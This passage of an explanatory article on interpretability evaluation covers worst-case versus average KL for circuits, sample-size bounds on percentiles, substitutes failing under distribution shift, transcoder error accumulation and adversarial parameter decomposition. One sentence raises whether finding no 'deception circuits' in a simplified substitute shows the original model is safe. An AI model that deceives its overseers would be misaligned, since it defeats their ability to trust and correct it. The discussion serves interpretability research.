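| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Matching the prompts cut the naming circuit's average KL by almost 90%, but its maximum by only 40%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test, which uses unmatched prompts, by arguing that the published explanation of this circuit doesn't involve the place or the object, so changing them should make no difference.

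The prompts with the highest KL were ordinary sentences. In the worst pair, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The full model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". In six of the ten worst pairs, the gift was a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The other four involved a basketball, so romantic context can't be the whole explanation. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same second prompt, so those failures depended on the ablation as well as the input.

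The greater-than circuit did better. Its top answer matched the full model's even in its ten worst pairs, with any second prompt allowed. However, eight of those pairs used the same prompt, about a dispute that began in 1694.

With matched prompts, KL never exceeded 0.60 nats, yet the top answer changed in six of the ten worst cases. For a prompt about 1520, for example, it changed from "30" to "21", which is also a valid answer. Because the top answer stayed the same in another case with a KL above 5 nats, choosing a suitable measure still matters when looking at the worst cases.

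### How many prompts are enough?

The highest KL in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, so two laboratories with different sample sizes can't compare their maxima. A percentile doesn't have this problem. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show how to find an upper bound $\hat x_p$ on the true percentile $x_p$:

1. Choose a percentile $p$, such as 0.99, and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$.
2. Measure KL on $n$ independent samples and sort the values from lowest to highest.
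3. Use the value at position $\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n\rceil$ as the bound, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The bound fails only if at least that many samples fall below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability $p$, so

$$\Pr(\hat x_p\ge x_p)=F\bigl(\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n\rceil-1;\,n,\,p\bigr)$$

where $F(k;n,p)$ is the binomial probability of at most $k$ successes in $n$ tries. For the 99th percentile with a tolerance of 0.005, 95% confidence takes 1,049 samples. The bound is then the sixth-highest value. About ten of the 1,049 samples should come from the worst 1% of cases, and the chance of getting fewer than six is about 5%.

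Using the highest sampled value as the bound requires only 299 samples, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05, but that bound is usually looser. Neither bound covers the worst 1% of cases. Covering all but one case in a million would take about three million samples.

The samples must also be independent. The million pairs in the main test were not independent, because they reused the same 1,000 prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest treating them as 1,000 samples, which gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile.

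An average is harder to guarantee, because one very rare input with an enormous loss can dominate it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, limit the loss by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction. If the loss then stays within a range of width $w$, the true average exceeds the average over $N$ independent passages by at most $w\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2N)}$, with 95% confidence. For a range of 19 bits per token and 1,000 passages, this margin is 0.7 bits, far more than the differences researchers usually want to detect.

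Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use such margins to bound the original model's average loss, given the loss of a version with an SAE. Their bound includes the average absolute change in loss per passage, so an increase on one passage can't cancel a decrease on another, though changes within a passage can still cancel out. They count the bound as informative if it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess, and it was for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Meeting this low standard shows that the SAE keeps some of the information needed for prediction, but the model with the SAE could still behave quite differently from the original.

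### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

All these guarantees apply only to inputs like those in the sample. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends. With those vectors reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

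A simplified model can also do better than the original on unfamiliar inputs. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend to a single token, the simplified model matched the original on new patterns and did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A researcher studying the simplified model would therefore have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

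Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement did not fall on Java code with deeper nesting. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such words to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the new languages. They suggest that a simplification keeps the features that vary most in familiar data and may drop weaker ones that the model needs for other data. Their models were small, and they simplified only one component at a time.

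Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, explain geometrically how SAEs and transcoders can lose part of the activation on new kinds of text. Both learn the directions in which activations are largest on their training text. On other text, such as text in a different language, the largest activations may point in directions that the learned ones don't cover. Lim and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how much of the activation is lost, both proportional to the squared distance between the two sets of directions.

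They also rotate the learned directions to fit activations from the new text. When they tested this by ablating individual features, it worked at least as well as retraining on that text. The bounds, however, apply to activations, not outputs.

Reporting results separately for each kind of text would reveal such gaps. *FaithfulSAE* (2025), for example, trains SAEs on several datasets and reports each SAE's cross-entropy increase on every dataset. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires proof that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the model's output throughout a continuous region around chosen inputs. Such a proof rules out failures between sampled points, but only within that region.

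### Clean inputs and accumulated errors

A substitute could match the original's outputs on every input and still work differently inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, asks whether researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a substitute can conclude that the original is safe. Changing which other parts of the model are replaced or removed can show whether the substitute computes the same thing as the original.

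*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does this by testing its transcoders on the original model's activations (the "clean-input" test) and on activations that contain errors from earlier transcoders (the "error-propagating" test). The table gives the increase in cross-entropy, in nats, when transcoders (one per layer) replace all four MLP blocks of a small model, and the increase for the paper's own weight subcomponents. Where an entry is a single figure, it is the best result.

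| Substitute | Clean-input test | Error-propagating test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with accumulated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| Weight subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Each kind of transcoder did well in the test that matched its training and badly in the other. Transcoders trained one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats when each was the only replacement, but by 0.56 to 0.99 nats when all four were in place. The paper concludes that transcoders trained with accumulated errors learn to compensate for those errors instead of reproducing each block's computation.

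Averaging the two tests would give a number that describes neither. The error-propagating result is needed for running the whole replaced model, while the clean-input result suits the study of one block's computation. The weight subcomponents were more consistent, although the best transcoders beat them in matched tests. The paper attributes this consistency to training with many different combinations of subcomponents partly ablated.

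### Removing parts in the worst combination

That training is called adversarial parameter decomposition. For each token, a second network estimates how important each subcomponent is, from $g=0$ for unnecessary to $g=1$ for essential. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1$$

An essential subcomponent always stays whole, while $r$ determines how much of an unnecessary one remains. Ideally, the output would match the original's for every combination of $r$ values. There are far too many combinations to check, so training uses some random ones and some optimized to maximize KL.

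This is stricter than removing all the unnecessary parts at once. If two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions, removing both may change nothing, even though removing either one alone would. The stricter test also rules out explanations that are only lookup tables. Someone could invent a separate component for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text. Using only the right component for each text would match the model's output perfectly without explaining how the model works. Adding the "unnecessary" components back in various combinations would expose this, because they would interfere with one another.

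Random removal raised the model's cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.84. In the final evaluation, KL from the original was 0.24 nats under random removal and 0.93 under adversarial removal. Part of this gap may arise because the random test altered only some of the weight matrices on each run. A separate test showed how KL grew as the optimizer took more steps:

| Optimization steps | KL from the original (nats) |
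|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a KL of at most 10.8 nats. The optimizer searched for the worst removal but had to use the same $r$ values for all 128 passages in a batch, so these figures are averages over inputs and tokens, not maxima.

Defenders of averages can also cite this table, because a published maximum depends on how hard someone searched for it, and the worst combination may be one nobody would use.

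*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. A model can contain many circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 of these circuits each move a logit up or down by 0.01 at random. Together they typically move it by about 1, because most of the noise cancels. If an optimizer removes every circuit that pushes the logit down, the remaining 5,000 or so push it up by about 50. This would greatly change the output without showing that the decomposition had missed anything important.

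Requiring the same $r$ values across a batch makes it harder for the optimizer to exploit noise on a single input. The paper does not settle how much robustness is enough, but suggests considering which removals researchers might want to make in practice, and on which inputs. For example, researchers deleting a model's knowledge of biology would remove the same parts on every input, so an unexpected change on one unrelated prompt would matter less than a change on many.

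The objection that worst cases are unnatural is much weaker for inputs than for ablations. For example, a sentence about Sean giving away a basketball is a normal input for the naming circuit, and finding it did not require an optimizer.
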